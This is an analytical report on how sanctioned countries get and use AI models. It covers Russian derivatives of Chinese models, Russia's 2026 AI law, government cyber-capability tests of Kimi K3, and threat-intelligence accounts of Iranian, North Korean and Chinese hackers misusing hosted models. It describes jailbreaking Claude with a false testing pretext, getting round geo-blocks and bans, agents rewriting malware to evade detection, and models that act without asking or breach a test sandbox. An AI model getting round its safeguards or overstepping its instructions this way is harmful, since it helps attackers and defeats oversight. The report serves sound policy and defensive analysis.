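A state-controlled bank with enough money and chips can train models from scratch, as Sber has done, so the Russia Program overstates the problem when it goes further and argues that Russian companies "cannot train them from scratch". The result may not justify the expense, however. In Sber's own comparison, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across fifteen benchmarks, just behind DeepSeek V3.2 at 61.0, and scored less than half as much as DeepSeek on a test of working in a computer's command line. DeepSeek had published V3.2 for anyone to download and has since released stronger models. Smaller companies can reasonably conclude that their money is better spent on adapting free Chinese models.

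Chip controls have therefore had a mixed effect on safety. They have made it harder for Russia to build powerful models of its own, which was their purpose. They have also encouraged Russian companies to fine-tune foreign models, which requires little hardware and can loosen the models' safeguards. Some would have done this anyway because it is cheap, as start-ups do in countries with plenty of chips.

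### What customers use on Russian clouds

Many Russian businesses rent access to models from a domestic cloud company, the third of the four routes, rather than run the models themselves. These were the main models on Yandex AI Studio in the first half of 2026, according to figures Yandex gave the newspaper Kommersant, cited in Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*:

| Models | Share of tokens processed |
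|---|---|
| Yandex's own | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 7.5% |
| Others | 3.8% |

Openly Chinese models had at least 34.7 percent of the traffic, but a larger share depended on Chinese weights. Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio* lists Alice AI LLM among Yandex's own models, so part of their 54 percent also descends from Qwen. Qwen and its descendants accounted for between 21.2 and 75.2 percent of the traffic. The upper figure assumes that all of the 54 percent descends from Qwen, but Yandex also offers models it trained itself, such as YandexGPT 5 Lite, and has not published a breakdown.

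The 7.5 percent for gpt-oss illustrates how little geo-blocking affects published weights. OpenAI refuses to serve Russian customers, but Yandex sells them access to an OpenAI model and also offers Google's open-weight Gemma.

Use of Chinese models is growing quickly on the other large Russian clouds. On MTS's MWS Cloud, it was 11 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, and Qwen ranked first, followed by GLM and Kimi. Cloud.ru, once part of Sber's group, reported that its total traffic had grown 18-fold in under eight months and that much of the demand was for Chinese models. Neither company gave absolute numbers, so use may still be small. Token traffic also grows faster than the number of customers when customers start using agents, which may process thousands of tokens per task.

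This growth is hard to reconcile with the reported collapse in chip imports, because running models also requires chips. Cloud providers may have had spare capacity from the years when smuggled servers were plentiful, and more efficient models would also help. Still, the growth suggests that the shortage has not yet stopped Russian businesses from using AI.

Market participants told Kommersant that Chinese models were popular because they were cheap, nearly as good as American ones and easier to pay for under sanctions. A Russian business that could legally buy ChatGPT might therefore still choose Qwen for its price. These figures describe business customers, who are a different group from visitors to DeepSeek's website.

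Yandex AI Studio also offers models fine-tuned on a customer's own data, and this fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Russian law gives Yandex little reason to test those models for safety.

### The July 2026 AI law

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. It applies to models with at least one billion parameters and creates two privileged categories. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it in full. A "national" model may include openly licensed foreign components, as long as the Russian developer controls them.

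In both cases the model must generate its answers and store its data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The government must also verify that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The detailed criteria are due to take effect in March 2027, so no one yet knows exactly how officials will apply them.

Alice AI and T-Pro seem to fit the "national" category well, since they are built on Qwen, which has an open licence. GigaChat is the most obvious candidate for "sovereign" status.

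The government had planned a tougher law. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* describes how officials rewrote the draft in June, dropping compulsory labels on AI-generated content and leaving liability for a model's mistakes to later regulations. Under that draft, only sovereign and national models could receive state support or operate in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport networks. Other systems already in use could stay in use until September 2032 if they processed their data in Russia. It did not ban foreign models.

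If the final rules keep that restriction, they could unintentionally reduce safety. A power company that now runs an unmodified copy of Qwen would have to move to a Russian derivative. Researchers around the world have tested Qwen's refusals and published the results. The derivative might work better in Russian, but its owner would not have to show that it kept Qwen's safeguards.

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian security software group InfoWatch and lobbies for the country's technology industry, attacked the bill for "fundamentally ignoring security issues". She said it contained no safeguards for the trustworthiness of AI and almost none for citizens' rights, such as the right to refuse an automated decision. She also said it would entrench Sber and Yandex. InfoWatch sells security products and would gain from stricter requirements, but her description fits what is known of the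 law. The government check covers legality and values. Officials could decide that complying with Russian law includes refusing to explain how to make a bomb, but the law does not require developers to test whether a model refuses, or whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in an email.

The law also aims to promote Russian AI abroad. Sber told Reuters in June that it was targeting countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. The Atlantic Council points out that the law leaves open whether these customers would receive a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia. If companies that build on Qwen follow Sber into these markets, a health ministry there could end up with a Chinese model that a Russian company has retrained and a local contractor has adapted again.

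### Political refusals are a different matter from safety

Russian chatbots refuse many questions, but the best-documented refusals are political. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested how models from several countries answer questions about political figures in different languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. Models from other countries showed no clear tendency to refuse more in their home language.

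Both also gave identical, ready-made refusals, which suggests that a filter outside the model was often responsible. Sber's paper does mention a "censorship filter" in the company's hosted service, and The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* reports that Sber uses a separate censorship model so strict that it makes GigaChat "simply unusable". According to The Bell, Russian chatbots cannot discuss the war in Ukraine, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin. Some refusals had causes other than censorship, though. The 2025 study counted an answer as a refusal if the model said that it had never heard of the politician.

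A filter on Sber's servers does not come with the downloaded weights. An informal test in *iva's shortform*, a web forum post, fits this explanation. iva put 21 politically sensitive questions, such as who started the war in Ukraine, to an open-weight version of GigaChat 3. The model refused two in English and three in Russian, and gave pro-Russian answers to three more in Russian. When iva asked a Qwen model similar questions about China, 19 of its 21 answers favoured the Chinese Communist Party, in both English and Chinese. The sample is very small, and an AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, but the gap between 3 and 19 is wide.

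If that gap is real, Alibaba trained its political line into the weights, while Sber mostly added censorship afterwards. A Russian model built on Qwen may then inherit Chinese political behaviour along with the programming skills. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused 42 percent of anti-government requests that had little potential to lead to collective action. They refused much more often when asked to help mobilise people, even for lawful, peaceful and pro-government causes. T-Pro's further training may have removed this behaviour, or it may have reinforced it, since Qwen and DeepSeek generated many of the answers used in that training. Finding out would require testing T-Pro on the same requests.

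None of this shows how Russian models respond to dangerous requests. A chatbot that won't say who started the war may still help write a convincing phishing email, and a safety test that counts every refusal would mistake political censorship for caution. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tried to separate censorship from caution by testing models on political prompts with little or no malicious intent. DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 both refused some of these prompts, so the problem also affects models from outside authoritarian countries.

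In April 2026, the deputy minister of digital development, Alexander Shoitov, called for censorship of both the questions users ask AI models and the answers they receive. A filter that can block a question about Putin could also block one about nerve agents, if the operator chose to include it. But Russia's new law gives companies a strong incentive to filter political questions and a much weaker one to filter dangerous ones.

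### Military use

The Russian armed forces also build on foreign open-weight models. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes a strategy of adapting Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use instead of training large models from scratch. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that developers run these models on closed military premises, which is the fourth route, a model run privately.

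Language models do not yet seem to be used much in combat. The Russian military rates its language technology at 1 to 3 on a nine-point readiness scale, which means early experiments. It rates its image and sensor processing at 6 to 9, a range that includes systems already in combat. Those systems recognise targets in drone footage, and some build on YOLO, a family of open models that detect objects in images rather than generate text.

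Refusals do little to prevent such uses. An object detector has no refusals to remove, and a military that wants a language model to help plan an attack can remove the model's refusals itself. Hardware is a more promising place to apply pressure because Russia's drones depend heavily on American electronics, even though its civilian language models increasingly depend on Chinese weights. Of the 705 AI-related components Bondar identified in drones recovered from the battlefield, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9 percent came from Chinese companies.

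## The Kimi K3 tests, and who could repeat them in an excluded country

A Russian bank can look up how well T-Pro handles Russian or mathematics. It is harder to find out what the model would do for a thief, or what it might do after a clerk's careless instruction. Often the nearest evidence is a foreign test of the Chinese model it is based on. Several of those tests were run by CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 23 July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the model on its own services a week earlier and had promised the weights by 27 July. The assessment covers only hacking, not biological weapons or mistakes the model might make in a clinic.

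### One complete break-in out of ten

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on two exercises. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. The score depends on how much the exploit achieves. At the lower levels, it triggers the flawed code and makes it crash. At higher levels, it reads and writes memory that should be off limits, then takes control of what the attacked program does next. At the highest level, called arbitrary code execution, an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine.

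The other exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold there and tries to complete a chain of 32 steps without human help, using at most 100 million tokens. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain.

| Measure | GLM-5.2, previous best open model | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
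| Flaws on which the model reached the top rung, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the strongest two |

The American ExploitBench average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3's 32 percent measures progress up the ladder, so it doesn't mean K3 defeated a third of the flaws. In the network exercise, K3's one success raises its average, and the other nine attempts ended around step 15.

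An attacker who can keep trying cares less about the average result than about the chance of a complete break-in. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts on similar networks would produce at least one complete break-in about 65 percent of the time. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, because one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent.

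Moonshot's safeguards did not keep K3 from attempting either exercise. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to find out the most those models could do, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the tests did not compare K3 with the versions customers get. A criminal with a K3 account could expect roughly the results in the table, but one using an American service would first have to get past its refusals and monitoring. For a criminal, the practical gap between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the gap between 32 and 76 percent.

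The other test conditions mostly make K3 look more dangerous than it is. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a route through it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, so an alert security team would probably have stopped some of these runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in, though many clinics and town halls would fit that description.

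The assessment is also narrow. K3's overall rating for hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The weights were still unpublished, so they were evidently testing the hosted version rather than the file that a Russian cloud company would later download.

### How far open models trail, and what they cost

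AISI published a broader estimate in the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. These two results give the range of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

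AISI trusts the network result less because it has few simulated networks and because a model that stalls may be unable to carry out the next attack or may have lost track of a long plan. Only eight of the 70 short tasks require the skill of someone with more than ten years in the field, so they are weak evidence of how well a model can do the hardest work. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

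Refusals barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, and the testers asked again.

AISI also compared costs at the prices that the developers advertise.

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
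| A task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

V4-Pro's price is very low, but on The Last Ones it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model that was already behind the frontier. An attacker using V4-Pro would save money on easy jobs but still fail at hard ones. The price is also for hosted access. Someone who runs the weights privately pays for chips and electricity instead, which could easily cost more in a country under chip controls.

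Newer open models have since done better. Software makers often publish the fix for a security flaw before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim has to click only once. The task differs from ExploitBench, but in July K3 had not produced a complete browser exploit.

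After K3, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot's account of reducing the model's ability to write exploits was frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out.

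AISI then tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and reported on 8 December that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 is one of the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department ordered withheld from foreigners in June. About five months after that order, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

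This result doesn't show that Moonshot's cuts failed. Breaking into a network takes a lot of work besides writing exploits, such as finding passwords and moving from one machine to another. The cuts may have reduced only the exploit-writing. But they have limited value while the original K3 remains available to anyone.

The most capable models have improved since then. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, and neither did GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that network as better secured than The Last Ones, with no route planted for the model to find. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run.

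AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a slightly longer gap using GLM-5.3 and an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other areas. The steady lag is only mildly comforting, because closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded in spring 2026, and an open model had made the same gains by the end of the year.

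### What it takes to repeat the tests

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running K3 on linked groups of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on, for efficiency, but does not require that many. About ten Nvidia H200s would hold the weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. A tester can tolerate slow answers better than a cloud company can, but ten attempts at The Last Ones may use a billion tokens, which would take more than eleven days at a thousand tokens a second.

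Commey notes that K3's hardware requirements limit attackers as well as testers. If a laboratory in Havana can't run K3 to test it, its neighbours can't run a private copy for attacks either.

Most local derivatives are much smaller than Kimi K3. At two bytes each, T-Pro's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes, so they fit on a single Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Any company that can fine-tune a model already has enough hardware to test it.

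Skilled people are harder to find. At the prices in AISI's comparison, ten attempts at a simulated network would cost $12 with V4-Pro and $460 with GLM-5.2. Building the network is the main expense, because it takes experts who know how companies set up their systems and how intruders get through them. AISI designed its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which has up-to-date knowledge of real attacks on British organisations. Experience with earlier models also helps, because a score of 32 percent would mean very little without a series of other results to compare it with. CAISI had tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and it later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out.

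Testers also need tasks that nobody has published. If a benchmark and its solutions are on the internet, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score will rise without any new ability. ExploitBench is public, so a university in Minsk could run that half of the K3 assessment itself, but it would have to build its own substitute for The Last Ones.

Dangerous tests can cause accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. They argue that the models did as instructed and that OpenAI had failed to enforce any limits, and they reject the popular account that the models had "gone rogue". Hugging Face used GLM-5.2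 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If one of the world's richest AI companies can lose control of a test, a small institute repeating the K3 exercises could too.

Finally, someone needs the power to act on the results, and even the British and American testers had little of it. They reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights days later. The White House's new voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and reportedly leave out open ones. A regulator has more power over the organisations that use a model. A central bank, for example, could forbid banks from connecting an untested model to their payment systems.

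### Testing capacity in Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and North Korea

None of the five countries belongs to the main international group for this work, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the group's present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In July 2026, AISI (2026) listed the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, which makes most of the models in question, is not a member either.

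Membership would give a country's testers colleagues to learn from, but it wouldn't provide any chips. China has proposed a different forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised cooperation through it in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Cuba is the only one of the five countries in those regions, and the cooperation might not include testing.

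Russia is the best equipped excluded country to repeat the tests. MTS rents out Kimi models on its cloud, Sber has engineers who can train a large model from scratch, and Russia has an established computer security industry. Its companies could almost certainly run ExploitBench on the models they sell, but they have no reason to. Officials could add tests for hacking or for obedience to malicious instructions when they settle the detailed criteria for the new AI law, and Russia would have the people to run them.

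Belarus could rent computing power from Russian clouds, or use Russian models and depend on whatever testing their makers have done. Because of the American embargoes, an institute in Iran, Cuba or North Korea would have to get smuggled Nvidia chips or do without. Iran and North Korea have state hackers who understand attacks very well and may already be running tests like AISI's, since attackers also want to know which model gets furthest. But they would not want to publish the results or see the model's safeguards improved.

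A good score on a national benchmark can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Companies in Russia compare their models on MERA, which Clark describes in *Import AI 417* as a leaderboard for Russian-specific tasks. Sber's GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.67 overall and came sixth, behind models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The overall score measures ability. T-Pro beat the original Qwen on MERA, which showed that T-Bank's training had worked, but a model that writes better Russian also writes better phishing emails. Sber also reported scores on a harmlessness test, which comes closer to measuring danger but does not test whether a model will write malware on request.

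Testing refusals in Russian or Persian is much easier than building a simulated network. The language experiments used translated requests, an automatic judge and, in the Korean study, three native speakers to check the judge. A university department in Tehran or Minsk with one good chip could do the same and find out within weeks whether a local model had lost its refusals. Excluded countries could therefore run the test that matters most for their own derivatives, even if most could not repeat the full K3 assessment.

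### Why foreign results do not settle the matter for a derivative

British and American testers examine the model as the Chinese developer released it. A derivative has different weights, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken its refusals and may change its abilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal of further training. K3 usually got about halfway through a weakly defended network, while K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on better-defended ones. The networks differ, so nobody can say exactly how much the extra training added, but anyone who judged October's K3.1 Pro by the July assessment of K3 would have badly underestimated it.

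Few companies in excluded countries could match Moonshot's training budget, and T-Bank wanted to improve a model's Russian rather than its hacking ability. Test results for an original model are probably a fair guide to what an ordinary local derivative can do, but a poor guide to what it will refuse to do. The uncertainty about refusals hardly matters for hacking with K3, because its safeguards failed before anyone had modified it. It matters more for requests that the original does refuse, and for requests in languages that the foreign testers never tried.

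K3's behaviour can change even if nobody changes the weights. Moonshot trained K3 to work with a full record of its earlier reasoning. If the surrounding software fails to pass that record back, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model, K3's output "may become highly unstable". Moonshot recommends software it knows is compatible, such as its own. A ministry that connects K3 to an in-house program could have this problem even with an exact copy of the model that AISI and CAISI tested.

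### How an accident could happen and go unnoticed

In its launch notes, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction, which the company calls excessive proactiveness. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. Other developers also train their agents for such tasks, so some other models probably behave this way too.

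Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a Chinese model in Spanish, checks that its Spanish is good, and installs it in a Cuban hospital with permission to edit patient records. A clerk asks it to clean up duplicate records. Two patients share a name and a date of birth, and the model merges their files without asking. One patient's penicillin allergy disappears from view. Nobody intended harm, and a test of harmful requests would not have caught the fault. To find it, the contractor would have had to give the model ambiguous office tasks and watch what it did.

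Moonshot's remedy is to write explicit limits into the instructions that the model receives with every task. This works only if the model follows them reliably, and further training can change whether it does. The hospital may also not know about the warning, because Moonshot published it under the name Kimi K3 and the contractor may sell the derivative under another name.

How soon anyone notices depends on the institution. A bank reconciles its accounts, so a misdirected payment will probably turn up within days. In a hospital, the harm may look like ordinary illness. A ministry that wrongly rejects a pension application may never find out, because the letter looks like any other refusal and the applicant may not know that a model was involved.

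Even then, other users may not hear about the failure. The provider of a hosted model can spot the same failure across thousands of customers. With private copies, each owner sees only its own failures, and Alibaba or Moonshot learns of them only if somebody reports them. To do that, the hospital would first have to find out whose model it was using. The developer would then have to work out whether the fault lay in the original weights or in the contractor's training, without having seen the contractor's version. Unless national rules require hospitals and banks to report such failures, the next hospital to buy the same product will not learn what went wrong at the first.

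A fix to the original model may also fail to reach models derived from it. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, but a contractor who had built a derivative of K3 would have to rebuild it from the new weights to get any fixes. By then the contractor may have moved on to other work, or may see no need to replace a model nobody has complained about.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk from AI in computer security comes from how organisations deploy and contain it, and that any organisation can contain AI on its own machines. The Cuban hospital could let the model suggest merges for a clerk to approve, and keep nightly backups. Neither precaution requires 64 accelerators or a foreign institute's help, but the hospital has to know that the model may act without asking.

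## Iran and North Korea: state hackers, foreign accounts and downloaded models

Iran and North Korea are the hardest test of whether exclusion works. Both are under American embargoes, and both governments employ skilled hackers, the users that exclusion most aims to stop. Unlike a hospital in Havana, state hackers have reason to hide which model they run. Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found on their own services. These reports leave little doubt that Iranian and North Korean groups have used the leading American models, but they reveal much less about whether the same groups also run downloaded ones.

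### Iranian users of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

APT42 is a hacking group backed by the Iranian government. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the group used Gemini to find official email addresses and research its targets' possible business partners. The hackers gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get the target to reply. They also used Gemini for translation and to help write and debug malware. Google disabled the accounts it had traced to the group.

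Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, collects cases from AI developers and security firms in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers Claude accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Iranian user | Service | Documented use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
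| APT42 | Gemini | Researching targets, planning approaches to them, developing malware | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| CyberAv3ngers | ChatGPT | Researching industrial control equipment | OpenAI, cited by Recorded Future |
| Storm-0817 | ChatGPT | Translating LinkedIn profiles into Persian | OpenAI, cited by Recorded Future |
| Ababil of Minab | ChatGPT | Refining a script for a destructive attack on an American vehicle-tracking service in April 2026 | Recorded Future |
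| Three state propaganda institutions | Claude | Planning and writing influence campaigns | Anthropic |
| Two domestic security units | Claude | Building software to identify and monitor Iranians | Anthropic |
| An unnamed group | Claude | Profiling hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and disguising malware | Anthropic |

The propaganda staff got past Anthropic's block with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. Some of their documents carried their institution's branding. Anthropic identified all three institutions by combining these disclosures with public information about the people involved.

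The two security units operated 16 accounts between them. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Claude refused when the units openly asked for profiles and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. A request to fix a database screen or build a browser add-on looks much the same whoever sends it. One unit was already using such an add-on to secretly collect people's identities from social networks, and closing the unit's accounts could not take the add-on out of use.

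Exclusion did help Anthropic in one respect, by giving it one of its reasons for banning the units. They had broken its rule on supported regions, which applies whatever the software is for.

### Faster work, familiar methods

Iran's government put down large protests in January 2026, and the United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February. Recorded Future examined Iran's use of AI between January and June and concluded that AI had very likely accelerated the country's existing capabilities rather than created new ones. Iranian hackers relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and data-wiping software, as they had before language models were common. They used AI to help with research, translation and code.

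In January, a group that the security company HarfangLab calls RedKitten targeted human rights activists with files presented as lists of dead protesters. HarfangLab found several signs that the group had used AI to build the campaign quickly. It also found hasty work and a poor grasp of the technology, which the AI had not made up for.

Google's findings are similar. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase in which attackers used malware that used AI while it ran. Three months later, the group said it had not yet seen state hackers achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

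Speed can still change the outcome of an attack. The best example is a Russian group, apparently the state-linked hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic, which does not serve Russia either, found that the group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to spot an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to build new ones, but automation could remove most of that time. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

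The wartime figures are harder to interpret because a war would produce more attacks with or without AI. Phishing emails aimed at Gulf countries rose by nearly 130 percent in 2026, according to the security company Bitdefender. Recorded Future thinks AI made its clearest difference in propaganda. Explosive Media, a group whose customers include the Iranian government, could produce a two-minute animated video in about 24 hours. Such videos depend on image and voice generators, so they provide little evidence about access to language models.

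### North Korea: false recruiters and false employees

North Korean hackers have long approached engineers with fake job offers. One group, which Google calls UNC2970, used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. The Google Threat Intelligence Group says such requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research. A real recruiter would ask many of the same questions, so refusing to answer them would also inconvenience a lot of honest customers.

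Another group, APT45, was easier to recognise. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known security flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group judges in the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that the resulting collection of attacks would have been impractical to manage without AI. APT45 is a partial exception to the pattern in Iran because, although each step was familiar, the group could not realistically have done so many by hand.

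By November 2026, Chinese and North Korean hackers were also using AI to analyse stolen information and spread through networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

North Korea also makes money by placing its citizens in remote technology jobs under false identities. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work at large American technology companies. That year OpenAI banned accounts used to write CVs and application letters in what looked like the same kind of scheme. Microsoft reported that the North Korean workers also used AI to alter photographs for their false identities, and it suspended 3,000 of their Outlook and Hotmail accounts.

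The fraud predates the chatbots, but Anthropic's account suggests that AI changed who could take part. Some of the workers apparently could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. North Korea previously needed years to train people for such jobs, which limited how many it could place.

A ban would probably affect these workers more than hackers, because an employee who cannot program needs a chatbot every working day, while a hacker may only ask for occasional help. But open-weight models also do routine programming well, and many of the workers live in China or Russia, where such models are easy to find. A banned worker could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek without the employer noticing, and no AI company would be well placed to report how many have done so.

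### The Chinese campaign that Anthropic stopped

The best-documented case of hackers from a blocked country gaining access to an AI service involves China. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude, which it does not offer in China. It disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and falsely told the model, Claude, that it was testing defences. The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

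That percentage can make the campaign sound more autonomous than it was. People still made the key decisions, and they had to check Claude's output because it included exaggerated and invented findings. Independent analysts noted that most of the tools were unsophisticated and open source. Using a model to coordinate so many of them against so many targets was new.

Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. Geo-blocking had failed to keep the group out, but because Claude was a hosted model, Anthropic could connect activity against thirty victims and cut off the group's access, though not soon enough to prevent every break-in.

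If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company could have done this. Each victim might still have noticed the intrusion into its own network, but would have had no easy way to learn about the others. In September 2025, the group would have had to accept a weaker model for that privacy. It would give up less capability now, because by June 2026 the best open-weight model did about as well on a simulated network as a Claude model released after the campaign.

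The software around the models has spread too. In March 2026, experts cited in Goldman's *Iran has the intent—and increasingly the tools—for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) said there was no public evidence that Iran could run AI agents at the level of the Chinese campaign. By September, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working, and that public attack frameworks supplied much of the necessary software. These frameworks do not have to run on an American model. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

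### What providers see and what they miss

Providers can measure changes in misuse of their own services that outsiders cannot see. In a separate study of hacking on its service, Anthropic classed 33 percent of the actors as medium or high risk in the first half of the period covered and 56 percent in the second. Some of that rise could reflect better detection, or minor offenders leaving for other services. No comparable figure exists for models run on private machines.

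Providers also miss misuse on their own services. Some criminals hide by stealing API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, so that their activity appears under a customer's name. Anthropic found one politically motivated hacker who had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes more organised methods, including middlemen who disguise where requests come from and software that keeps opening new trial accounts.

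Banned users can return through the same channels. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Bangladesh is not an excluded country, but an Iranian with foreign phone numbers could do the same.

Some middlemen also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' login details. Someone in Tehran who buys access this way may not know which model they are using or who else can read the conversation.

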